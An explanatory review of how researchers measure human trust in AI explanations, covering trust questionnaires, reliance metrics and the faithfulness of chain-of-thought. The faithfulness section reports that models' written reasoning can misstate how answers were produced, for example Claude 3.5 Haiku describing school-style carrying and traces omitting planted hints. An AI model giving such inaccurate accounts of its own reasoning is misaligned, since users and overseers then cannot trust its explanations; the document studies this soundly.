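# Measuring human trust in AI explanations: ratings, reliance and error detection

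## What trust in an explanation means and how it is measured

Many AI systems give reasons along with their answers. An image classifier that screens for skin cancer may highlight the part of a photograph that most influenced its verdict, and a chatbot may print several paragraphs of working before it answers a physics question. Researchers in psychology and human–computer interaction study whether people who read such explanations report more trust in the system, act on its answers, and notice when an answer is wrong. They have used the word "trust" for all three. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, suspect that this loose usage explains some of the conflicting results in research on explainable AI (XAI).

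Research on trust in machines predates chatbots and grew out of work on autopilots, factory controllers and ship navigation, where people sometimes relied on failing machines or rejected good ones. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

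### Trust as an attitude

*Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Much of the later work borrows this definition. A person faces no uncertainty if they can check an answer at a glance, and they are not vulnerable if they lose nothing by a wrong answer. In either case, a high "trust" rating probably reflects something else, such as a liking for the interface.

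Lee and See place this attitude in a sequence taken from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour. Suppose a nurse watches a dosage program get ten calculations right and forms a belief about its record. The nurse comes to feel comfortable with the program (attitude), plans to use it on the night shift (intention) and then enters the dose it suggests (behaviour). Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or who find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also matter. Trust therefore guides reliance but does not fully determine it, and a researcher who sees only the behaviour cannot infer the attitude from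 it.

Trustworthiness, unlike trust, is a property of the system. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) separate the two in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, because people often trust a model that does not deserve it, and even the most trustworthy model will leave some people unconvinced. Explanations can easily create a mismatch between trust and trustworthiness. When a program writes an explanation after its answer, the answer is no better or worse, but the reader may feel differently about it.

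### Three measurements and an invented case

Researchers measure how readers respond to an explanation in three main ways. They can ask people how much they trust the system, usually on a rating scale, which measures *stated trust*. They can observe whether people adopt the system's answer, which is *reliance*. Or they can ask people to judge whether the answer, or the reasoning behind it, contains an error, which is a *detection judgment*. In *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, Miller (2022) calls trust as an attitude "perceived" trust and trust as behaviour "demonstrated" trust.

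Scharowski and colleagues use two experiments from 2019 to show how much findings can depend on the way trust is measured. Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. They defined trust as the percentage of cases in which a person accepted the machine's prediction, and found that heatmaps and examples increased it. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues showed people different interfaces to a university admissions algorithm, measured trust with a survey scale, and found that explanations made no difference to it. The tasks also differed, so the choice of measure may not fully explain the disagreement. But someone who read only the abstracts would think the two experiments had tested the same thing.

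An invented case isolates the effect of the measure. Forty office workers answer tax questions with the help of an AI tool. Each worker does ten questions with the tool's answer alone and ten with a short explanation added, and in each set the tool is right six times and wrong four times. For every question the worker marks the tool's answer correct or incorrect and then submits a final answer. After each set the worker rates the tool from 1 to 7. The averages come out like this:

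| Measure | Answer alone | With explanation | Did the explanation increase trust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust (1 to 7) | 4.1 | 5.2 | Yes |
| Reliance (tool's answers submitted, of 10) | 8 | 8 | No change |
| Detection judgment (tool's answers marked correct, of 10) | 8 | 6 | No, it fell |

These results are consistent with each other. The rating rose because the explanations exposed some of the tool's mistakes and the workers liked being able to see them. The workers marked more answers as wrong but often submitted them anyway, because they knew too little tax law to supply better ones.

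The workers' *sensitivity*, meaning how well they separated correct from incorrect outputs, was higher with explanations. In both sets they marked five of the six right answers correct, but they accepted three of the four wrong answers without explanations and only one with them. The bottom row doesn't show this improvement because a plain count of acceptances mixes sensitivity with *response bias*, a person's general tendency to say "correct" or "incorrect" whatever the evidence.

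### What the trust is in

Trust also has to be trust in something, and studies are often vague about what. Visser and colleagues point out that a researcher may care about trust in one decision, in a type of AI, or in AI generally. Studies of explanations may also concern trust in the explanation itself. A reader can find an explanation clear but disbelieve the answer, or accept the answer but think poorly of the system that gave it. Yet studies can easily treat a response about one of these as evidence about another, for example by concluding that people trust the AI because they called its explanation helpful.

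Some recent studies ask separately about the answer, the explanation and the system. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked participants after every problem whether the AI's answer was correct, how confident they were, how much they trusted it and whether the explanation helped. They asked about the system as a whole only at the end.

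People may still give similar answers to questions meant to measure different things. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 15 skin-lesion predictions to each of 418 people in the UK, who rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The three ratings were strongly correlated, with correlations between .87 and .93. Perhaps people do not distinguish between these ideas. Or they may distinguish between them, but a layperson looking at a mole has no reason to trust a prediction except that it seems accurate.

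The same participants also filled in a questionnaire about the whole system. Some of them had learned beforehand that a small rotation or blur of the photograph could change the AI's prediction. Their case-by-case ratings differed from those of people who had received the least information. But their questionnaire scores did not reliably differ once Ventura and colleagues adjusted for how trusting participants had been at the start, so a study using only the questionnaire would have missed the effect.

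### What people see

In older systems, an explanation is usually a set of *feature highlights*. A separate calculation estimates which parts of the input mattered most, and the display marks them. Ventura and colleagues showed participants a saliency map, in which colour marks the pixels that most influenced the classifier. For text, a method called LIME uses a simpler model to approximate the original and highlights the words that mattered.

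Language models produce several kinds of written explanation. A *reasoning trace* (or chain of thought) is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. A *summary* condenses the trace. A *post-hoc explanation* comes after the answer and justifies it. Users seldom know which kind they are reading. According to Palod and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show what appear to be summaries and withhold the raw traces, while DeepSeek's R1 shows the trace itself.

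The change from highlights to prose explanations matters a great deal for measuring trust, because people respond to a paragraph of fluent reasoning as they would to a colleague explaining how they worked something out. A heatmap, by contrast, looks like the output of an instrument.

### Convincing and faithful

Those habits can mislead, because a convincing explanation may not be *faithful*, meaning it may not reflect what produced the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, distinguish faithfulness from *plausibility*, which is how convincing an explanation seems or how closely it matches human reasoning. A reader can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but judging faithfulness requires some access to the model, or at least repeated experiments on it.

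Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, break faithfulness into four conditions:

- *Causal relevance*: the steps matter. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and the answer stays the same, the step was idle.
- *Causal dependence*: the conclusion really hangs on the stated reasoning.
- *Completeness*: the text discloses every critical factor.
- *Soundness*: the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as logical correctness.

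They are inconsistent about soundness. They list it among the jointly necessary conditions but grant that a model can reason badly and report that reasoning faithfully. Such a report is valuable for error detection because it lets a checker see the mistake.

The running example is a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, so the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm. If someone adds a false line to the prompt saying that the sides sum to 32 cm, a model may write out the same steps but answer 32 cm, without mentioning that it copied the number from the prompt. In another kind of failure, the model writes that the third side is 16 cm, then adds 13 cm in the next step and gets the correct total. The written steps would not have led to that total, so the model reached it some other way.

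Real models behave similarly. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, computed 36 + 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described the carrying method taught in schools. This is likely because people usually explain sums that way, and developers train models to produce coherent, helpful text. *State over Tokens* (2025) makes the general point that a trace may be a valid path to the solution without being the path the model took.

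Researchers disagree about how often this happens. In the usual test, they plant a hint in the prompt, pick out the cases where it changed the answer, and check whether the model's text mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 openly available reasoning models and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. In a keyword count from the same study, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers, so someone who reads only the answer misses most of the acknowledgements. Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without a planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work in which models answered "Yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X.

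Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a trace that omits the hint may only be incomplete, as any short account of a vast computation must be. In some models, more than half of the traces that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Across 16 traces per question, one small model mentioned a professor's suggested answer at least once in nearly 90% of cases, although extra traces barely helped when the hint was in the prompt's metadata. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations from the best models corrected about a third of the mistakes that other models made in predicting the behaviour of the model giving the explanation.

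So the texts do contain information. But the distinction between "unfaithful" and "incomplete" matters less to someone reading a single trace than to theorists, because either way the trace leaves out the factor that decided the answer.

Readers do not seem able to tell whether an explanation faithfully describes how a model reached its answer. Palod and colleagues gave some participants R1's own reasoning traces and others a post-hoc defence of R1's answer written by a different model, DeepSeek V3. Participants called the explanation helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer in 56.5% of responses to the traces and 83.0% of responses to the defences. The exact gap is uncertain because each group had only 25 people. Still, participants rated the defences helpful far more often, even though the defences have a weaker claim to describe R1's reasoning, so helpfulness ratings cannot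 be used to measure faithfulness.

### Why more trust is not the goal

Much of the field has assumed that explaining a system will, and should, raise trust in it. Visser and colleagues, who discuss this "explainability-trust hypothesis", note that explanations can also be used to reveal that a system is wrong. An explanation that does this well should lower trust in the answer it accompanies.

Miller distinguishes warranted trust in a trustworthy system and warranted distrust of an untrustworthy one from two mistakes, trusting an untrustworthy system and distrusting a trustworthy one. If explanation A produces higher trust ratings than explanation B, we can't tell which is better unless we know how good the system was. Miller proposes deliberately varying the system's quality, for instance by adding noise to a classifier, and checking whether trust falls when quality does. He also requires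 that participants face some risk and know it, because Lee and See's definition of trust includes vulnerability.

Researchers usually call the target *calibrated trust*, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. Lee and See call too much trust "overtrust" and too little "distrust". They also require *resolution*, which means that trust should change when the system's capability changes. For example, a tool might be right 95% of the time on arithmetic and 45% of the time on case law. A user who gives every answer a 70% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated over an even mix of the two, but that estimate doesn't help them decide which answers to check.

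Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, argue that researchers have stretched the ideal of calibrated trust too far. Calibration presupposes that somebody knows the correct answer. Their example is a hiker who asks an AI which path is shorter, gets a correct reply, follows it and is injured on an exposed slope in a storm. The reply deserved trust, but the hiker had asked the wrong question. They also observe that researchers measure calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, often by counting how many recommendations people follow, although the concepts differ. The objection about correct answers limits where experimental results apply more than it undermines them. Experiments on catching errors need an answer key, so their findings apply most safely to problems that have known answers.

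### Whether a measure can bear the weight

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. It is especially hard to establish for trust, which nobody can observe directly. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) restates the classic approach of the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, which is to check that a measure correlates with what it should (convergent validity) and is distinct from measures of different concepts (discriminant validity). The near-identical ratings in Ventura and colleagues' study fail the check for discriminant validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists two common problems: a measure can cover too little of the concept, or it can pick up something extraneous, such as the fluency of AI-written text.

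*Measurement reliability* is consistency. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluations of human–AI systems, divides it into stability over time, agreement between versions of a test, and agreement among a test's items, or internal consistency. The 30-item trust questionnaire that Ventura and colleagues used scored above .9 out of 1 on internal consistency. A reliable measure isn't necessarily valid, since 30 questions about how pleasant a screen looks might score just as high without measuring trust.

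The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines *reproducibility* as getting the same result from the same data and code, and *replication* as getting it again with new data. Ventura and colleagues published their data, so anyone can try to reproduce their result, but replicating it would take several hundred new participants. Whether dermatologists would respond as the British public did is a separate question, which the National Academies call *generalizability*.

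*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 definitions of a successful replication and found success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. Trust experiments may replicate more or less often than studies in these neighbouring fields, but even odds of replication are a reasonable starting guess for one that nobody has repeated.

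## Questionnaires: what a trust rating captures

*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published the most popular questionnaire in 2000 to measure trust in automated systems, and it is older than the systems researchers now use it on. People rate 12 statements about "the system" from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely").

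Seven of the scale's 12 statements express trust, for example by describing the system as dependable or reliable, or the respondent as confident in it or familiar with it. The other five express distrust. They describe the respondent as wary or suspicious of the system, or the system as deceptive, underhanded or likely to do harm. Many researchers *reverse* the distrust ratings, so that a 7 becomes a 1 and a 6 becomes a 2, and average all 12 ratings into one trust score. This average makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust, and most of the argument about the scale is over whether it is.

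None of the scale's 12 statements mentions an explanation. So when an experimenter shows explanations to one group and compares its scores with another group's, the scale measures only whether the explanations changed how people feel about the system.

### Where the statements came from

In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) based the scale on how people use the word "trust", whereas earlier questionnaires had followed their authors' theories of trust. The team gathered 138 words from older questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri, and asked seven graduate students of linguistics or English which ones had to do with trust. After some additions and deletions, 120 students rated how closely each of 96 words related either to trust or to distrust. Other participants judged how similar pairs of words were. The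 team then used cluster analysis, which groups items by similarity, to form 12 groups of words, and wrote a statement for each group.

Across the words, the average trust and distrust ratings also had a correlation of about −.95, so the more a word had to do with trust, the less it had to do with distrust. This suggests that the two words have opposite meanings, but it doesn't show whether one person can both trust and distrust the same machine. The participants were rating words, and different participants rated trust and distrust. If people rated words like "tender" and "bitter" for love and hate, those ratings would probably have a strong negative correlation too, yet plenty of people both love and resent the same brother. To find out whether trusting a machine rules out distrusting it, researchers have to ask the same people about both, for the same machine.

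Expert reviewers for George Mason University's HRI Scale Database, a collection of questionnaires for research on human–robot interaction, note that Jian and colleagues tested words, but the finished scale consists of statements. Jian and colleagues did not report how they turned the words into statements, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had tested the statements. The reviewers also note that the groups of words behind the scale seem to match the results for trust between people, although the scale is supposed to measure trust in machines.

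### How to test a scale

Testing often starts with internal consistency. The usual statistic is *Cronbach's alpha*. If the items vary about equally, it depends only on the number of items (k) and the average correlation between them (r):

alpha = (k × r) / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Twelve items with an average correlation of .5 have an alpha of .92. *McDonald's omega* also measures reliability but allows some items to reflect the underlying attitude more closely than others. If three items have correlations of .9, .8 and .4 with the attitude, omega is .76, while alpha, which in effect assumes that all items reflect the attitude equally closely, is .72.

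A high alpha doesn't show that a scale measures one thing. If the seven trust statements all correlated .7 with each other, the five distrust statements did too, and no trust statement correlated with any distrust statement, alpha for all 12 would still be .85. Researchers commonly treat such values as reassuring. *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, which uses a different trust questionnaire, reverses three items about risk and caution, adds them to the total and describes the resulting alpha of .87 as good.

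*Factor analysis* examines the grouping directly. It looks for a small number of underlying variables, called factors, that would explain why some answers rise and fall together. An item's *loading* shows how strongly it reflects a factor. In an exploratory analysis the researcher lets the data suggest the number of factors. In a confirmatory analysis the researcher specifies the structure first, works out the correlations that it implies, and compares them with the actual ones. Scharowski and colleagues judged the match mainly by three indices:

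- *CFI* compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated. It should be at least .95.
- *SRMR* is the typical gap between the implied and the actual correlations. It should be no more than .08.
- *RMSEA* measures misfit with an allowance for the model's complexity. It should be below .06.

A scale with a clear factor structure can still measure the wrong thing, so researchers also check convergent validity. Comparisons between groups also require *measurement invariance*, which means that the same score reflects the same attitude in each group. One of Jian's statements is that the system provides security. A network engineer may think of encryption and a retired teacher of feeling safe, so a difference between their scores might not reflect a difference in trust. To test for invariance, a researcher fits the model in each group and checks whether the factors match, then whether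 the loadings match, and then whether people with equal trust give the same answers to each item.

### One factor or two

Scharowski and colleagues ran most of these tests on the Jian scale in a preregistered experiment, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses before collecting data. Each of 1,485 people in the United States watched a video of a chatbot and another of a self-driving car. One system behaved well and the other badly. The bad chatbot made basic factual errors, such as saying that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. After each video, participants filled in the scale, with "AI" in place of "system".

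The one-factor model failed on all three fit indices, with a CFI of .887, an SRMR of .085 and an RMSEA of .157. An exploratory analysis suggested two factors, corresponding to trust and distrust. Scharowski and colleagues recommend dropping the statement about being wary, which loaded equally on both factors, and the one about being familiar with the AI, which was only weakly related to the other statements.

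A two-factor model improved the fit, but the fit was still not good. When the team tested the shortened scale on each video separately, it fitted acceptably only for the bad chatbot. The scale may therefore lack invariance, so a researcher who uses it to compare trust in a car with trust in a chatbot may be comparing different things. An earlier study by three of the same researchers also found two factors, but it used only one AI, which estimated property values and always performed well.

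In an earlier draft of their paper, Scharowski and colleagues also tested a scale that Robert Hoffman and colleagues had proposed for research on explainable AI. People rate its eight statements, which are about the tool rather than its explanations, from 1 to 5. A single-factor model fitted well, with a CFI of .986, an SRMR of .021 and a slightly high RMSEA of .073. It also fitted well for each of the four videos, except on one index for one video. The evidence is mixed, though, because the property study had found the Hoffman scale sound only after removing an item. A single factor is also easier to obtain when seven of the eight statements are positive. The only negative one is again about being wary, so the scale can't measure distrust separately. For trust alone, the choice of scale hardly matters, because Hoffman scores correlated at .93 with Jian's trust statements.

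McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, report results more favorable to the Jian scale. In each of two studies, 270 Americans read a short story about an AI system, such as an assistant that recommends phone plans. In the first study, some readers were told that the assistant's last recommendation had worked out well, and others that it had left them stuck for six months with poor reception and too little data. The second study varied the assistant's integrity by having it either rank plans on merit or put sponsored ones at the top without telling the customer. In every comparison, readers gave the better system much higher trust scores. People who said they generally trust machines also tended to give higher scores. The scores were mostly unrelated to how much people trust other humans, which is a reason not to use questionnaires about human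 trust unchanged for AI.

McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, and in their first study the "wary" statement again belonged to both. But they kept all 12 statements and the single total because the high internal consistency (an alpha of .94) suggested that the items measure something similar. Scharowski and colleagues strongly advise against a single total. On the numbers alone, I think they have the better argument, because two quite separate sets of items can produce an alpha nearly that high.

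McGrath and colleagues also raise the possibility that the second factor reflects how people respond to negative statements rather than a separate attitude of distrust. All the distrust statements are negative. Someone who skims the page and ticks 5 throughout agrees that the system is reliable and also that it is deceptive. Enough such people would make trust and distrust look less opposed than they are, even if nobody felt ambivalent.

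The data on emotions are some evidence that the difference between trust and distrust is real. In Scharowski and colleagues' experiment, pleasant feelings correlated at .41 with trust but only −.17 with distrust, while unpleasant feelings correlated at .46 with distrust and −.32 with trust. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, each set of feelings would correlate equally strongly with both. However, the unpleasant feelings and the distrust items are both worded negatively, so a habit of answering negative items in a certain way could explain part of the pattern. A better test would include negatively worded trust statements ("I cannot count on the AI") and positively worded distrust statements ("I double-check what the AI tells me"). Scharowski and colleagues accept that their design can't settle the question.

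### Two users with the same score

If trust and distrust are even partly separate, a single total can hide large differences between people. Take an invented scale with equal numbers of trust and distrust statements, and two users of the same chatbot:

| User | Average on trust statements | Average on distrust statements | Distrust after reversal | Single total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent newcomer | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
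| Ambivalent regular | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

A newcomer has barely used a chatbot and has no strong feelings about it. A regular user happily lets it write poems but checks every scientific reference it supplies, an example Scharowski and colleagues use to illustrate high trust alongside high distrust. Both users score 4, even though the regular user's attitude may be well calibrated and the newcomer has not yet formed an attitude to calibrate.

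The same arithmetic can hide the effect of an explanation. Suppose explanations help people see why good answers are good and where bad ones go wrong, so that trust and distrust each rise by a point. The total doesn't change, so the experimenter reports that explanations made no difference.

### What moves a rating when the system stays the same

The wording of the Jian scale seems to favour high scores. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found that the original version is skewed toward positive ratings, and counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. The skew may be partly because some of the distrust statements are accusations, and a person can have no confidence in a program without thinking it underhanded. Someone who answers "not at all" to all 12 statements gets an average of 3.5, close to the middle of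 the scale, because the five distrust statements are reverse-scored, which turns their 1s into 7s.

Later data fit this account. With the two weak statements removed, the bad chatbot in the videos averaged 1.78 for trust. If distrust were the exact opposite of trust, it would have averaged 6.22, but it averaged 4.60, perhaps because a chatbot that calls the sky brown seems more incompetent than deceptive. McGrath and colleagues had separate groups rate the same poorly performing phone assistant, which averaged 3.45 on the full scale and 2.66 on a version with only three trust statements. A skew like this matters little when a study compares two groups on the same scale, but it can mislead someone who reads an average of 4.2 as proof that people trust a system on balance.

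The order of the statements may also affect the ratings. The five distrust statements come first in the standard form, so people consider whether the system is deceptive before they consider whether it is dependable. This could make them more suspicious, or it could make the milder statements that follow easier to agree with. Randomizing the order would at least keep one sequence from affecting everybody in the same way.

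Ratings also depend on when people give them. Before use, a rating can only reflect expectations. In the first study by McGrath and colleagues, people who generally tended to trust machines also reported more trust in systems that had performed well (correlations of .41 to .67), but this tendency had no reliable relationship with trust in systems that had performed badly. Bad experience apparently outweighed the general attitude, although the pattern was less clear when the stories varied integrity. The statement about familiarity also complicates comparisons before and after use. Someone who works with a mediocre tool for a month will become familiar with it, and changing that one answer from 1 to 7 raises the average of the 12 answers by half a point.

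Most studies measure trust once, at the end. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) describes an experiment in which 75 people did 40 rounds of a memory task with an automated aid and rated their trust after every round. Their adjustments showed outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result, and a contrast effect, in which people judge something differently depending on what they compare it with. A single rating at the end reflects whatever participants remember of these changes.

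Contrast could also affect studies that show several explanations side by side. Readers have little to compare a fluent paragraph with when they see it alone, but next to a bare answer they will notice that only the paragraph gives reasons. Side-by-side ratings are therefore suited to finding out which explanation people prefer, while ratings of one explanation at a time are closer to ordinary use, in which a user reads a single answer from a chatbot. A study's design can also introduce contrast unintentionally. Everyone in the experiment by Scharowski and colleagues saw one good and one bad system, so the second rating may partly reflect the first video. Random ordering balances this effect between the groups, but seeing both systems may still have made the gap between their ratings larger than it would be among people who saw only one.

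### The case for short scales

Rating twelve statements after each of 40 rounds would require 480 answers. Long questionnaires interrupt the task and may change how people approach it, so McGrath and colleagues looked for the statements that captured most of what the full scale measures. They chose three, about being confident in the assistant, finding it reliable and being able to trust it. In two further studies, with 182 and 180 people, the three-item form distinguished good systems from bad ones at least as well as the full scale. Ratings of a well-performing and a poorly performing assistant differed by 2.1 standard deviations on the short form and 1.6 on the long one.

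One item may be enough for some purposes. *Sensitivity of trust scales in the face of errors* (2022), a human–robot interaction study, found that a single question picked up changes in trust about as well as longer scales did. This may be because the items in a longer scale can be nearly the same question. The three-item form from McGrath and colleagues has an alpha of .97, which implies an average correlation of about .92 between its items.

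The objection is that these tests were easy. The robot study's conclusion applies to scenarios with distinct breaks in trust, and the phone assistant had either served the customer well or let them down. A scale that detects a difference of two standard deviations may still miss the effect of adding two sentences of explanation to an answer. Short forms also leave out content. The three-item form has no statements about distrust, so it can't distinguish the indifferent newcomer from the ambivalent regular user. It also has no statements about integrity. Its ratings did detect a difference when the assistant hid its sponsorships, but they can't show whether people thought the assistant was dishonest or just bad at finding phone plans.

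*Beyond Risk Reduction* reports a national survey in China that used six items from a 14-item scale of people's general readiness to trust automated technology, because long questionnaires lower response rates and data quality. Two of the six were meant to measure belief in the technology's competence, one through a positive statement and the other through a reversed statement about wariness. Answers to the two were barely related. Wariness has caused problems in several questionnaires, probably because it is compatible with trust. A careful driver, for example, can trust a car's brakes and still be wary on ice. One problematic item has a limited effect on a long scale, but here it made up half of a subscale.

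Trust ratings are also hard to compare across studies when researchers write their own questions. McGrath and colleagues cite a 2021 review by Kohn and colleagues, who found 30 different scales for aspects of trust in automation and many single questions that researchers had written for their own studies. If one experimenter asks "How much do you trust this AI?" and another asks "How confident are you in its advice?", nobody knows whether a 5 on one equals a 5 on the other. Kohn and colleagues recommend taking short measures from scales that have already been tested, as McGrath and colleagues then did.

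Even established questionnaires differ in what they count as trust. The supplementary materials for *How to Study Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* reproduce many of them. One, by Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor, includes statements about personal attachment, such as that the user would feel a sense of loss if the system became unavailable. Another, by Bonnie Muir, includes a question about how well the user can predict the system's behaviour from moment to moment. A user could be attached to a chatbot without believing much of what it writes, and could accurately predict the mistakes of a bad system.

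### Scales for language models

Researchers have begun to write questionnaires specifically about trust in language models. One of them, the Trust-In-LLMs Index of 2025, separates an emotional side of trust, called "closeness", from a cognitive side, called "reliance". The second name can confuse readers, because a questionnaire measures how much people say they trust a model, not how much they actually rely on it.

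Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, ask instead what qualities people believe a model has. They started from TrustLLM, a framework for testing models against technical benchmarks, and turned its dimensions into eight items on subjects such as truthfulness, privacy, fairness and transparency. They then had 752 users in the UK rate the language model they mainly used. One factor was enough to describe the answers, alpha was .90, and the scale showed measurement invariance between men and women. The participants' average age was under 29, so another study would have to show that scores mean the same among older people.

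The single factor is a little surprising, because truthfulness and privacy are different properties. A company could build an accurate model and handle its users' data carelessly. Perhaps users judge such properties together because they cannot observe most of them. Someone who doesn't know how a company stores conversations may rely on a general impression of the product. Similarly, the laypeople who assessed skin-lesion predictions gave nearly identical ratings for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy. The sample may also understate doubts about language models, because people seldom choose a model they distrust as their main one.

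Yankouskaya and colleagues suggest using the scale to track how users' views change over time and to check whether technical safeguards affect those views. It is less suited to experiments on explanations, because people use it to rate a model they have used for months. One unconvincing reasoning trace is unlikely to change their opinion of the model much, even if they reject the answer that came with it.

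## Advice-taking experiments: how reliance is calculated

To measure reliance, researchers give people problems along with an AI's advice and record whether they take it. The problems, such as judging whether a hotel review is genuine, usually have known answers, so researchers can also score whether taking the advice was a good idea. This scoring is difficult because one researcher can conclude that people followed the AI too often, while another concludes from the same answers that they didn't follow it often enough.

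### Before or after a first answer

In a *one-stage design*, people see the AI's advice with the question and answer once. The usual measure is the *agreement rate*, the share of final answers that match the AI's. This can overstate reliance, because people might have given some of the same answers without the advice.

Agreement with an AI can be a misleading measure of reliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 Americans factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. They kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. When the AI gave an answer without reasons, participants agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers but only 67.2% of its right ones. Many of them probably already leaned toward the wrong answer, so agreeing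 with the AI did not necessarily mean relying on it.

In a *two-stage design*, people answer alone, see the advice and then answer again. Researchers borrowed the method from studies of human advisers. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) argue in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that AI research needs it too, because the first answer shows what a person would have done without the advice.

The first answer can affect the second. People may stick to their first answer out of consistency, or because they have already thought of reasons for it, so they may look less reliant than if they had read the advice first. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, note that answering alone first can also be a form of *cognitive forcing*, a technique for getting people to think before they accept advice. They used the two-stage design anyway, partly to imitate a student who attempts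 a problem before turning to ChatGPT, and partly because they expected crowd workers who saw the advice straight away to accept it with little thought. Their participants could earn a bonus at each stage, which created another distortion because an unsure person could improve the odds of earning something by giving two different answers.

The one-stage design is better for studying people who ask a chatbot first, and the two-stage design is better for studying people who try the task alone first. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found two-stage designs in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed. But they excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, which probably removed many one-stage experiments.

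### One set of answers, several scores

An invented loan officer predicts whether each of 100 applicants will repay, then sees an AI's prediction and answers again:

| Who was right at first | Cases | What the officer did next | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | Kept the shared answer | 50 |
| Only the AI | 30 | Switched in 24 | 24 |
| Only the officer | 10 | Held firm in 4 | 4 |
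| Neither | 10 | Kept the shared answer | 0 |

The officer was right 60 times alone and 78 times with the advice. The AI was right 80 times. The standard measures give very different impressions of these decisions:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's, out of all answers | 90/100 = 90% |
| Over-reliance rate | Wrong advice that matches the final answer, out of all wrong advice | 16/20 = 80% |
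| Under-reliance rate | Right advice that the officer rejected, out of all right advice | 6/80 = 7.5% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | First answers corrected, out of those that were wrong when the AI was right | 24/30 = 0.8 |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | First answers kept, out of those that were right when the AI was wrong | 4/10 = 0.4 |

A one-stage experiment is enough to calculate the first three measures, because they depend only on the final answers. These measures include the 60 cases in which the officer and the AI agreed from the start. Both were wrong in ten of those cases, and these count as over-reliance even though the officer would have made the same mistakes alone.

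RAIR and RSR, proposed by Schemmer and colleagues, leave out all 60 cases and therefore require a first answer. An AI that confirms a mistake may discourage someone from looking again, and a researcher who uses only RAIR and RSR will miss that effect. Researchers haven't settled on one approach. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis count, ten score only final answers, ten use the approach behind RAIR and RSR, and two use a separate label for each of the eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer.

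RAIR and RSR are also easy to misread in isolation. Schemmer and colleagues tested them with 200 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine. By design, the AI judged half of the reviews correctly. One group saw only the AI's verdicts, while the other also saw highlights on the words LIME had identified as important. The highlights raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%, a borderline result (p = .05). RSR barely changed, from 71.9% to 69.5%.

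People in the first group switched 29.6% of the time when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, and 28.1% of the time when their first answer was right and the AI was wrong. They seem to have been reluctant to switch in general, and people who switched at random in 29% of disagreements would have had almost the same RAIR and RSR. Schemmer and colleagues took the group's high RSR as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice, but these rates don't really support that.

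Bo and colleagues therefore divide the first switching rate by the second:

appropriate reliance ratio = RAIR / (1 − RSR)

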